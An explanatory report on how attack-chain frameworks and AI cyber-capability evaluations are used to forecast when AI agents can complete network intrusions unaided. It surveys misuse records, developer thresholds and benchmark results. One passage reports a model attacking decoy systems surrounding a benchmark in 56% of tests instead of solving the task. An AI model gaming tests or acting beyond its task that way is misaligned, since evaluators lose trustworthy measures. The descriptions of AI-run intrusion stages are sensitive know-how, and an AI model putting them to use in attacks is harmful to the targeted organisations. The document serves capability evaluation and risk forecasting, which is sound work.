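# Using attack-chain frameworks to forecast when AI agents can complete full intrusions unaided

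## What a full intrusion is and how attack-chain frameworks divide it

An attack-chain framework models a computer intrusion as a series of stages, from the attacker's first research on a target to a final objective such as stealing data or taking over a network. Security teams built these frameworks to work out where they could detect or stop an attack. AI developers and outside evaluators now also use them to sort evidence about AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out step by step with software tools. Most of that evidence concerns one stage or a few consecutive stages. Forecasters want to use it to estimate when an agent will complete every stage between a stated starting point and a stated objective without human help, a property known as end-to-end autonomy.

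A forecast of when AI agents can carry out a full intrusion unaided depends heavily on what counts as one. An agent that finds a flaw in a company's web server has not yet stolen anything. If a tester places an agent inside the network and it then steals a file, it still has not shown that it could get in by itself.

### The Cyber Kill Chain

The best-known attack chain is the Cyber Kill Chain of the American defence company Lockheed Martin, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin set out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They took the term from US military targeting doctrine, where a kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the effects of a strike, and where a deficiency at any one point interrupts the whole process. Their version has seven stages:

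1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches, identifies and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to a program for remote access, and packages the two for delivery.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the package into the target's environment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code begins to run there, usually through a flaw in software, though a deceived user can serve as well.
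5. Installation: the attacker places a program on the machine that keeps access open.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to a computer that the attacker controls.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, which is typically to collect data and take it out of the network.

An attacker has to get through all seven stages, so a defender needs to block only one. Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to what most people in security believed. The conclusion holds more firmly for a single attempt than for a campaign. The groups they had in mind were well-resourced and tried again after each failure. In their illustration, one such group makes three attempts over seven months. Defenders block the December attempt at the delivery stage and discover a "zero-day" exploit, which targets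 a previously undisclosed flaw. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and a new delivery route. It gets past the defences that worked in December, but other defences stop it.

The 2011 description also includes a human operator, who takes direct control once the command channel is open. Hutchins and colleagues noted that these groups' malware needed manual interaction at this point. Forecasts about AI agents are largely about whether software can take over that operator's work.

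### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started its own catalogue of attacker behaviour, ATT&CK, in 2013. It is a matrix with tactics as the columns and techniques listed under each. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tactic is the reason for an action and a technique is the way an attacker carries it out. For example, obtaining account names and passwords is a tactic (Credential Access), and the catalogue lists many techniques for doing it, some with narrower sub-techniques. MITRE draws the entries mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, so a method that an AI agent invented would usually be added only after someone had seen and reported it.

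The matrix for business networks is much more detailed than the Cyber Kill Chain. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The matrix had 14 tactics until April, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. An analysis from before April that reports activity in "all 14 tactics" therefore uses different categories from a current one.

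The more important difference is that the stages of the Cyber Kill Chain follow one another, whereas ATT&CK tactics have no order and need not all occur in one intrusion. MITRE explains that this is because an attacker's goals change during an operation.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an attacker wants the design files of a company that makes industrial pumps. The table maps the intrusion onto both frameworks.

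| What happens | Cyber Kill Chain stage | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the company and its staff | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| The attacker prepares tools and infrastructure | Weaponization | Resource Development |
| The package reaches an employee's computer | Delivery | Initial Access |
| The attacker's code runs on that computer | Exploitation | Execution |
| The attacker makes the access last | Installation | Persistence |
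| The attacker begins to direct the computer remotely | Command and control | Command and Control |
| The attacker explores the network and gains passwords and wider permissions | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation |
| The attacker reaches the file server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| The attacker gathers the design files and takes them out | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration |

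The attacker also tries to look like a normal user throughout, which is the tactic Stealth. The intrusion is complete even though the attacker never breaks security software (Defense Impairment) or damages systems or data (Impact). The attacker may also use some tactics more than once. For example, if the file server needs a password the attacker doesn't have, they go back to Discovery and Credential Access before continuing.

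Counting completed stages or tactics can mislead a forecaster. Six of ATT&CK's fifteen tactics fall inside the last stage of the Cyber Kill Chain, so an agent that completes six of the seven stages may still have most of the work inside the network ahead of it. An agent could also show some skill in thirteen ATT&CK tactics, in thirteen separate tests, without ever having used the result of one step to choose the next. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found this gap at the AI developer Anthropic when they mapped misuse of its models onto version 18 of ATT&CK. Every action they recorded fitted a category, but the catalogue had no identifier for an AI system that ran the chain itself and decided in real time where to go next. Version 20 has since added techniques that involve AI.

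Developers often combine the two frameworks, using the Cyber Kill Chain to describe the progress of an attack and ATT&CK to describe the details. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

### Five conditions for an unaided intrusion

The claim that an AI agent carried out the pump-company intrusion unaided has a definite meaning only if we specify the starting point, the objective, the defences, the human help allowed and the success rate required.

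An agent that starts outside the network, knowing only the company's name, has every row of the table to complete. Many tests instead give the agent a foothold, meaning access to a machine inside the network. These tests skip the first six rows, so they provide no evidence about whether the agent could have got in.

The intruder's objective determines where the chain ends. Copying one set of files, taking control of every machine and halting production require different amounts of work. Some intruders want less than any of these, such as the attackers Hutchins and colleagues mention who use the first machine only as a stepping stone to other systems. Their intrusion ends once they control that machine, which is where many tests begin.

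Defences vary at least as much. The pump company may run outdated software with known flaws, or it may install every update and require a second proof of identity at login. It may also have an active defender, a person or system that watches for attacks and responds while they are under way. An agent that makes obvious mistakes can still reach the files if nobody is watching the network, but an active defender could shut it out within minutes.

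Human help is harder to define, because people can contribute before an attack as well as during it. Someone may choose the target, supply the tools, rent the servers, restart the agent when it stalls or approve its move from one stage to the next. End-to-end autonomy excludes help between the starting point and the objective but allows preparation, so anyone claiming it should state what people did before the agent started.

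An attacker may not need a reliable agent. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Independence is plausible when a tester resets a simulated network after each run. It is much less plausible against a real security team, which learns from each failed attempt. Hutchins and colleagues built their whole approach on using that learning to make attackers work harder to repeat an intrusion. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the defences the agent faced.

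Two definitions of "end to end" can differ on almost all of this. Under a lenient one, the agent starts from a foothold on an employee's computer, in a simulated network with outdated software and no active defender, and has to copy the design files at least once in ten attempts. Under a strict one, it starts with the company's name, faces up-to-date systems and a security team that responds, and has to get the files out in at least half of its attempts. Neither allows human input once the agent has started. An agent could meet the lenient definition and fail at the first step of the strict one, so a forecast date for "end-to-end autonomy" is of little use unless the forecaster states which definition applies.

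### Developers' thresholds

The leading AI companies have written their own definitions in documents that commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches a given level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), the September announcement in which OpenAI first rated a model Critical, gives two conditions, either of which qualifies a model for that level. The first is that the model can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without human intervention, for a wide range of important, well-protected systems in actual use. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

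Only the condition on whole attacks describes a full intrusion. A model that wrote excellent exploits but never entered a company's network would still qualify as Critical. The date of a Critical rating may therefore differ from the date of a completed intrusion, and it depends partly on a company's judgement about its own model. The criterion may also change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though OpenAI still applied the existing wording two weeks later.

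Other developers set different thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has compared its members' thresholds and found two recurring ideas. The first is uplift, meaning how much AI raises an attacker's success, speed or reach, and the concern is that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The second is a model that carries out end-to-end attacks with no human involved. Meta's "Cyber 1" threshold is of the second kind. It describes "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", with full patching and multi-factor login as examples of the protection. Microsoft, like OpenAI, has a level called Critical that mentions hardened targets, but Microsoft's wording covers what a model enables a human attacker to do. The next table compares these thresholds with the five conditions.

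| Threshold | Starting point | Objective | Defences | Human help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High (whole operations) | Not stated | An end-to-end cyber operation | "Reasonably hardened" | Operation automated; extent not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical (whole attacks) | Not stated | Any high-level goal, by a novel strategy | Hardened | The goal only | Not stated |
| Meta Cyber 1 | Not stated | Compromise of a corporate-scale environment | Best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login | Compromise automated; extent not stated | Not stated |
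| Microsoft Critical (expert attackers) | Not stated | Novel and effective strategies | Hardened | A well-resourced expert uses the model | Not stated |

No threshold in the table gives a success rate or a starting point. Meta's is the most specific about defences, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges there is limited consensus on what a security "best practice" is. The Forum also leaves open how much evidence should count as crossing a threshold. Two careful evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached Meta's threshold or OpenAI's.

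Anthropic's entry in the comparison covers a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, which combines uplift and autonomy in one category. The comparison is undated, and companies often revise these documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, was at version 3.4 by July. The wordings for Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic may therefore have changed, and are best read as examples of how developers have defined the threshold.

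### Basic testing terms

Evaluators have to specify conditions that a policy document can leave open, because they need to build a test. The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. CTFs take few resources to run and are easy to score, but they usually test one skill in isolation, with no wider network to cross.

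A cyber range is closer to an intrusion because it simulates a network of several machines, on which an agent can attempt many steps in sequence. The builders often plant a route to the objective, whereas a real attacker has no guarantee that one exists. Ranges also differ in whether they grant a foothold and whether they include an active defender, so results from two ranges may have little in common.

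Evaluators always test a model together with a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The same model can do much better with a good scaffold than with a poor one, and Guru and colleagues expect scaffolds to become the main thing that separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. A failed test is therefore evidence about one combination of model and scaffold, and the same model may succeed with a better scaffold.

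The token budget matters for a similar reason. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget is the maximum number it may use in one attempt. A small budget can cut off an agent that was still making progress. Models also differ in what they achieve with the same budget. OpenAI reported that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an exploit-writing test while producing far fewer tokens. Results at different budgets are hard to compare, and a score at a low budget is better read as a minimum estimate of what the agent can do.

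Finally, developers often run these tests with some or all of a model's safeguards switched off. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and separate systems that block them. With these in place, a low score might mean only that the model refused to try, and refusals can be common. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives "full testing of cyber risks" as the reason for reducing safeguards in internal evaluations. A score obtained without full safeguards is evidence of what the model can do for its developer, or for anyone who gets around the safeguards. An ordinary customer would get less help with an attack, and a forecast of misuse has to allow for the difference.

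## Recorded AI misuse mapped to the stages of an attack

Companies that provide AI models can see some of what attackers ask the models to do, and security firms find traces of AI use when they investigate breaches. Analysts can sort both kinds of record by attack stage. In April 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early, detailed attempt to use such records to decide what AI evaluators should test. They called their framework the most comprehensive of its kind to date. They also cited OCCULT, a benchmark from earlier that year that uses multiple-choice questions to test models' knowledge of attackers' tactics.

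### The cost argument

The framework starts from the fact that some stages of an attack have traditionally taken so much time, skill or equipment that only well-resourced groups could attempt them. Finding a zero-day flaw, for example, can take an expert months. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could make these stages much easier, so that many more people could carry out a sophisticated attack. Help with a stage that was already easy matters much less.

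They compare their method to the measurement of inflation, in which statisticians price the same basket of goods at intervals to see how costs change. The framework has four steps:

1. Put together a "basket" of representative attack chains.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, skill or money.
3. Test how far an AI model reduces the cost of those stages.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

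For the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. One of their main sources was a dataset on how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini model. Many of their examples are modest. Attackers researched publicly known flaws, looked up a target's staff, invented company profiles and tried to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive.

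They then chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a service until it fails), interception of communications, zero-day attacks and two kinds of attack on websites. They picked types that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for a company deciding what to test, but it excludes attacks where AI looked less useful, so the selection can't show how much AI helps attackers in general. Some of the seven are also not full intrusions. A denial-of-service attack, for example, can succeed without the attacker entering the target's network.

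### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a first list of bottlenecks from detailed reconstructions of real breaches by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit. They then asked ten offensive security experts at Google to assess thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. One or two experts assessed each attack, and a colleague commented on all their estimates.

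The researchers converted the days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost. The table gives the results. The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
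| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

Preparation took more than half of the cost, before the attacker did much on the target's network. The ranking of weaponization and reconnaissance looks fairly robust, but the average cost of the last stage does not, because excluding the SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers it from $525,000 to $16,500.

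The survey probably also understates the effort of deciding what to do. The experts had a detailed description of the attackers' actions at each stage, so they estimated the effort of carrying out steps that were already known. The original attackers had to work out those steps themselves, and so would an AI agent. The estimates also assume the skills of a Google expert. A novice might be unable to complete a stage that takes such an expert two days, and that stage would then be the novice's real bottleneck.

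### The tests and their results

Under the framework, tests should be realistic, with noisy data, limited information and defences, and should measure how much time or expertise a model saves. The first benchmark was a simpler set of 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, some set in simulated networks. Pattern Labs had not published the challenges, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

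Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and allowed it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the model can follow basic instructions) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

Success also varied by skill. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which covers avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible. It solved 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploitation. These percentages fit counts of 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to the published total of 11 of 50. If those counts are right, one more success would have doubled the reconnaissance score, so the differences between stages are only rough estimates.

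The researchers thought the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of exactly correct commands. Overall, it often got command syntax wrong, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of failed attempts. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

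The result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Fourteen months later, Guru and colleagues described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws, the area where Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored lowest.

Rodriguez and colleagues' criticism of other evaluations, that they paid a lot of attention to exploitation and too little to reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, has held up better. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) made the same point about evasion and persistence, and said that AI could be particularly effective there. The benchmark gives the criticism some support on evasion. On reconnaissance, the support comes from the cost survey and the misuse records, since the model failed most of the reconnaissance challenges. A forecaster who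 has only exploitation scores knows little about whether an agent could choose a target well or remain unnoticed for a month.

The researchers did not finish the fourth step. They published the success rates and a heat map of potential savings by stage, but not a numerical cost differential score.

### Cheaper attacks and unaided attacks

Even a complete set of cost scores would not show how close an agent was to end-to-end autonomy. If a stage accounts for a share *s* of an attack's cost, and AI cuts that stage's cost by a fraction *r*, the attack's total cost falls by *s* × *r*. Savings from different stages add up. On the survey's averages, halving the cost of weaponization would cut the total by about 18%. Eliminating the cost of both weaponization and reconnaissance would cut it by about 55%, but people would still have to do the rest of the work.

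Whether an agent can complete an intrusion unaided depends on the stage it handles worst. Installation accounts for only 3% of the average cost, but an agent that can't manage it can't complete the chain without help. A human who steps in for ten minutes adds almost nothing to the cost of an attack, yet the attack is no longer unaided. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the probability of completion from the chance of success at each step, not from cost shares. An agent could also finish an entire intrusion alone but cost more to run than the people it replaced.

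The cost argument still matters for forecasts of harm, because cheap attacks can do a lot of damage with a human in charge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, supports this argument. According to Anthropic, a politically motivated hacker, several separate criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic also thinks that commentators focus too much on AI-written exploits, and that the larger risk comes from savings across the whole attack chain. But it chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they show that such savings are possible but not how common they are.

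The number of zero-days in use is some indirect evidence that AI has made weaponization easier. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The rise could also have other causes, such as defenders getting better at noticing zero-days, and one month is a short period to judge by.

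### AI use by stage in 2026

The most detailed public count of AI use by stage comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. The accounts used AI for all 14 of the tactics that the catalogue then had, but very unevenly:

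| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (any technique) | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral Movement (any technique) | 6.5% |

Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation, Exfiltration and Impact together made up only 8.7% of the observations. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use models more in the early stages than once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find.

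The labels are a weak test of that claim, though it may well be right, because the same ATT&CK label can cover both a request for code and an agent at work in a victim's network. For example, collecting data also happens after a break-in, and the users of more than half of the accounts sought help with it, but some of them may only have wanted a program that would collect data later.

The 6.5% for Lateral Movement does not show how well agents can do it. Attackers may seldom ask for this help because models do it badly or refuse, because attackers already have tools that work, or because few of them get far enough to need it, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations. High counts are just as hard to interpret, because people ask for many things that don't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits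 appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated.

Anthropic's sample also contains only accounts that the company detected, banned and knew enough about to classify, so it is far from random. Google's misuse records have a similar gap, since a company sees activity on its own models most clearly. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with any developer, and the attack system at the centre of Google's November 2026 report used locally hosted models alongside commercial ones.

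Changes over time within one dataset should be more informative, since some of these biases stay roughly constant. Between the first and second halves of the study, requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a shift from gaining access to networks towards working inside them. In the longer study, Guru and colleagues more cautiously call it a "subtle directional shift" and say that the concentration on early stages remained stable over the year.

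Guru and colleagues also report a much larger change, a rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher. The rating adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, and they say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Other companies have reported a similar spread across stages, mostly without counts. Google reviewed attacks from 2025 and found that AI made attackers more productive "especially during early phases" such as reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a transition to "industrial-scale" use and listed exploitation and initial access among the main purposes. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface*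 (2026) found AI "across the entire lifecycle" of attacks. This is compatible with Anthropic's uneven figures, because AI can appear in every stage and still be rare in some.

By September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was willing to assume that all attackers used AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, knowing that an attack used AI no longer helps a forecaster much, and it is more useful to know how much of the work the AI did.

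One public tracker tries to record this. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a collection of published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. It lists 289 up to 17 November 2026 and classifies each by how much of the attack the AI ran:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
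| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The trend is steep and consistent with Anthropic's September report, in which AI directly executed or orchestrated steps in most of the operations while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But the tracker defines attacks broadly enough to include frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which involve no network intrusion. Of the 92 cases in which AI did attack work, the tracker lists 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as run by the AI on its own, and even those 25 may not have covered a whole attack chain. Publicity also affects the numbers, since journalists and security firms have more reason to write about an attack by an AI agent than about another phishing email. By its own account, the tracker counts what people noticed and wrote up, and 201 of its 289 entries have only one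 independent publisher as a source.

Google's November report went further than any of these counts by describing what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Even so, Hultquist said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Rodriguez and colleagues had also seen speed and scale as AI's main contribution nineteen months earlier, but by November 2026 attackers were leaving more of the work to AI.

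## Tests of separate hacking skills

Controlled tests show how well AI performs hacking tasks better than misuse records do, because the tester chooses the target and can check the result. Misuse records mainly show what attackers ask AI to do. Most public tests cover one skill, or a short sequence of skills on a single target.

The two common kinds of test are capture-the-flag (CTF) suites and exploit-development benchmarks. In exploit-development benchmarks, the agent already knows about a flaw and has to write an exploit for it. Both kinds mainly cover weaponization and exploitation. CTFs also involve some reconnaissance because the agent has to look for a weakness, but it is given the target and knows that a weakness exists.

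### Capture-the-flag suites

Many public CTFs come from competitions for human hackers. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from four competitions. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours, according to Yan in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023 and has built its own suite of tasks to test them. The skills include attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. The tasks have four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI estimates that apprentice tasks correspond to less than a year of experience and expert tasks typically to ten years or more.

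Scores have risen quickly. The success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 73% success rate on them, as reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

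By May 2026 the suite was close to saturation, where the best models score too near the maximum to be told apart. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. These results are compatible with the 73% from April because a task can be hard without being long, and because AISI had since received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI now keeps the low token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate time horizons.

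The token limit has a large effect on the scores. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI allowed 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. In a separate analysis, AISI found that each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings, so a model's scores at those two limits could differ substantially.

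These skills also spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best of them trail closed models by about four to five months on AISI's narrow tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap is wider on simulated networks, though AISI treats that result as weaker evidence.

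### Exploit development

An agent that nearly solves a CTF task gets the same score as one that never gets started. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far the agent gets. Lee and Brumley chose 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, because V8 is widely used and heavily protected. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the developers' fix, and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. The benchmark records 16 possible outcomes, grouped into five tiers.

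The next table covers four of the nine models and shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each level. Lee and Brumley gave every model three attempts and combined the results.

| Outcome | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained limited control inside the engine's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
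| Gained control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the flawed code was easy because the fix shows where it is. The hardest part for the public models was escaping the sandbox, a barrier that confines damage to the engine's own memory. If the benchmark had counted triggering a flaw as a success, as many others do, GPT-5.5 would have scored 27, fairly close to Mythos Preview's 37. But on the outcome an attacker wants, GPT-5.5 scored 0 and Mythos Preview scored 18. GPT-5.5 achieved that outcome once when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's coding tool instead of their simple scaffold, so the scaffold mattered, but much less than the model.

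In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI used ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The most capable US models exploited 20 of the 41 flaws on average to run their own code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at these tasks. On its own, the 32% could be mistaken for the share of exploits that Kimi K3 could complete.

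Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. Any benchmark built on published flaws risks contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI was concerned about this, so it built a second set from 20 severe V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra managed to run its own code on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in one of its exploit chains, which memory of published solutions can't explain.

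OpenAI's experts also led tests against other protected products. Astra built an attack that took over a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, then ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI reports these as separate results, not as one continuous attack, but each goes further than an exploit inside a browser engine.

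An agent can also get a good score by cheating. *ExploitGym* (2026) is a larger benchmark that covers ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. OpenAI placed decoys in the systems surrounding the benchmark's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Lee and Brumley guard against simpler shortcuts by changing the secret values at each check, so an agent has to demonstrate an ability rather than just claim it.

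### Real products without planted flaws

In all of these benchmarks, somebody knew beforehand that the target had a flaw. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, mostly removes that certainty. Irregular gives the agent a real product and an objective, such as reading the messages on a phone, without planting a flaw or telling the agent where to look. The products include phones, routers, databases and online services, with many of their normal defences in place. Some challenges use older versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these because they test a different ability.

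A few of the challenges cover more of the attack chain than a typical CTF. One begins with an incoming text message and requires access that survives a restart of the phone, so the agent must complete delivery, exploitation and installation, all on a single device.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates by difficulty level were:

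| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. The difficulty levels are only a rough guide to how hard the challenges are for models. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Irregular has to predict difficulty from features such as a product's complexity and the scrutiny it has already received, because the challenges have no known solutions. The Elite result shows that Astra still couldn't solve some challenges in September, but not how much better a model would have to be to solve them.

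Scores are also hard to compare over time. Products change and their flaws become public, so Irregular considers two models comparable only if it tests them on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. FrontierCyber should therefore take longer to saturate than a fixed set of puzzles, but it is less useful for tracking trends over several years.

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In the same month, OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The companies may mean different things by "hardened". For example, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox in the challenge where Astra exploited a browser engine. The amount of human help may also have differed, since experts led OpenAI's tests.

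Irregular's suite of 22 smaller "Atomic Challenges" gives a more detailed picture by skill:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must both be evasion challenges, given its perfect scores elsewhere. Evasion was one of the areas Rodriguez and colleagues had said evaluators were neglecting. The Gemini model they tested in early 2025 did best at operational security, a related skill, but its challenges were different, so the results don't show that AI has become worse at hiding. They do suggest that evasion isn't improving as fast as exploitation, although 22 challenges and two models are too few to establish a trend.

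### Breaking into a single server

A test can also start one step earlier, by giving the agent only a server's address. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models this way in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. They objected that other evaluators often tell the agent which software is running or where to begin. Each of their 300 servers ran one service with a known flaw, plus one or three services without known flaws. The agent succeeded if it gained a shell, a connection through which it could run commands on the server.

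The models' success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview highest and Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. Adding safe services made little difference, so the better models could usually work out which service to attack. Success rates correlated strongly with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability (0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server). Developers who improve a model for ordinary work may therefore unintentionally make it better at break-ins.

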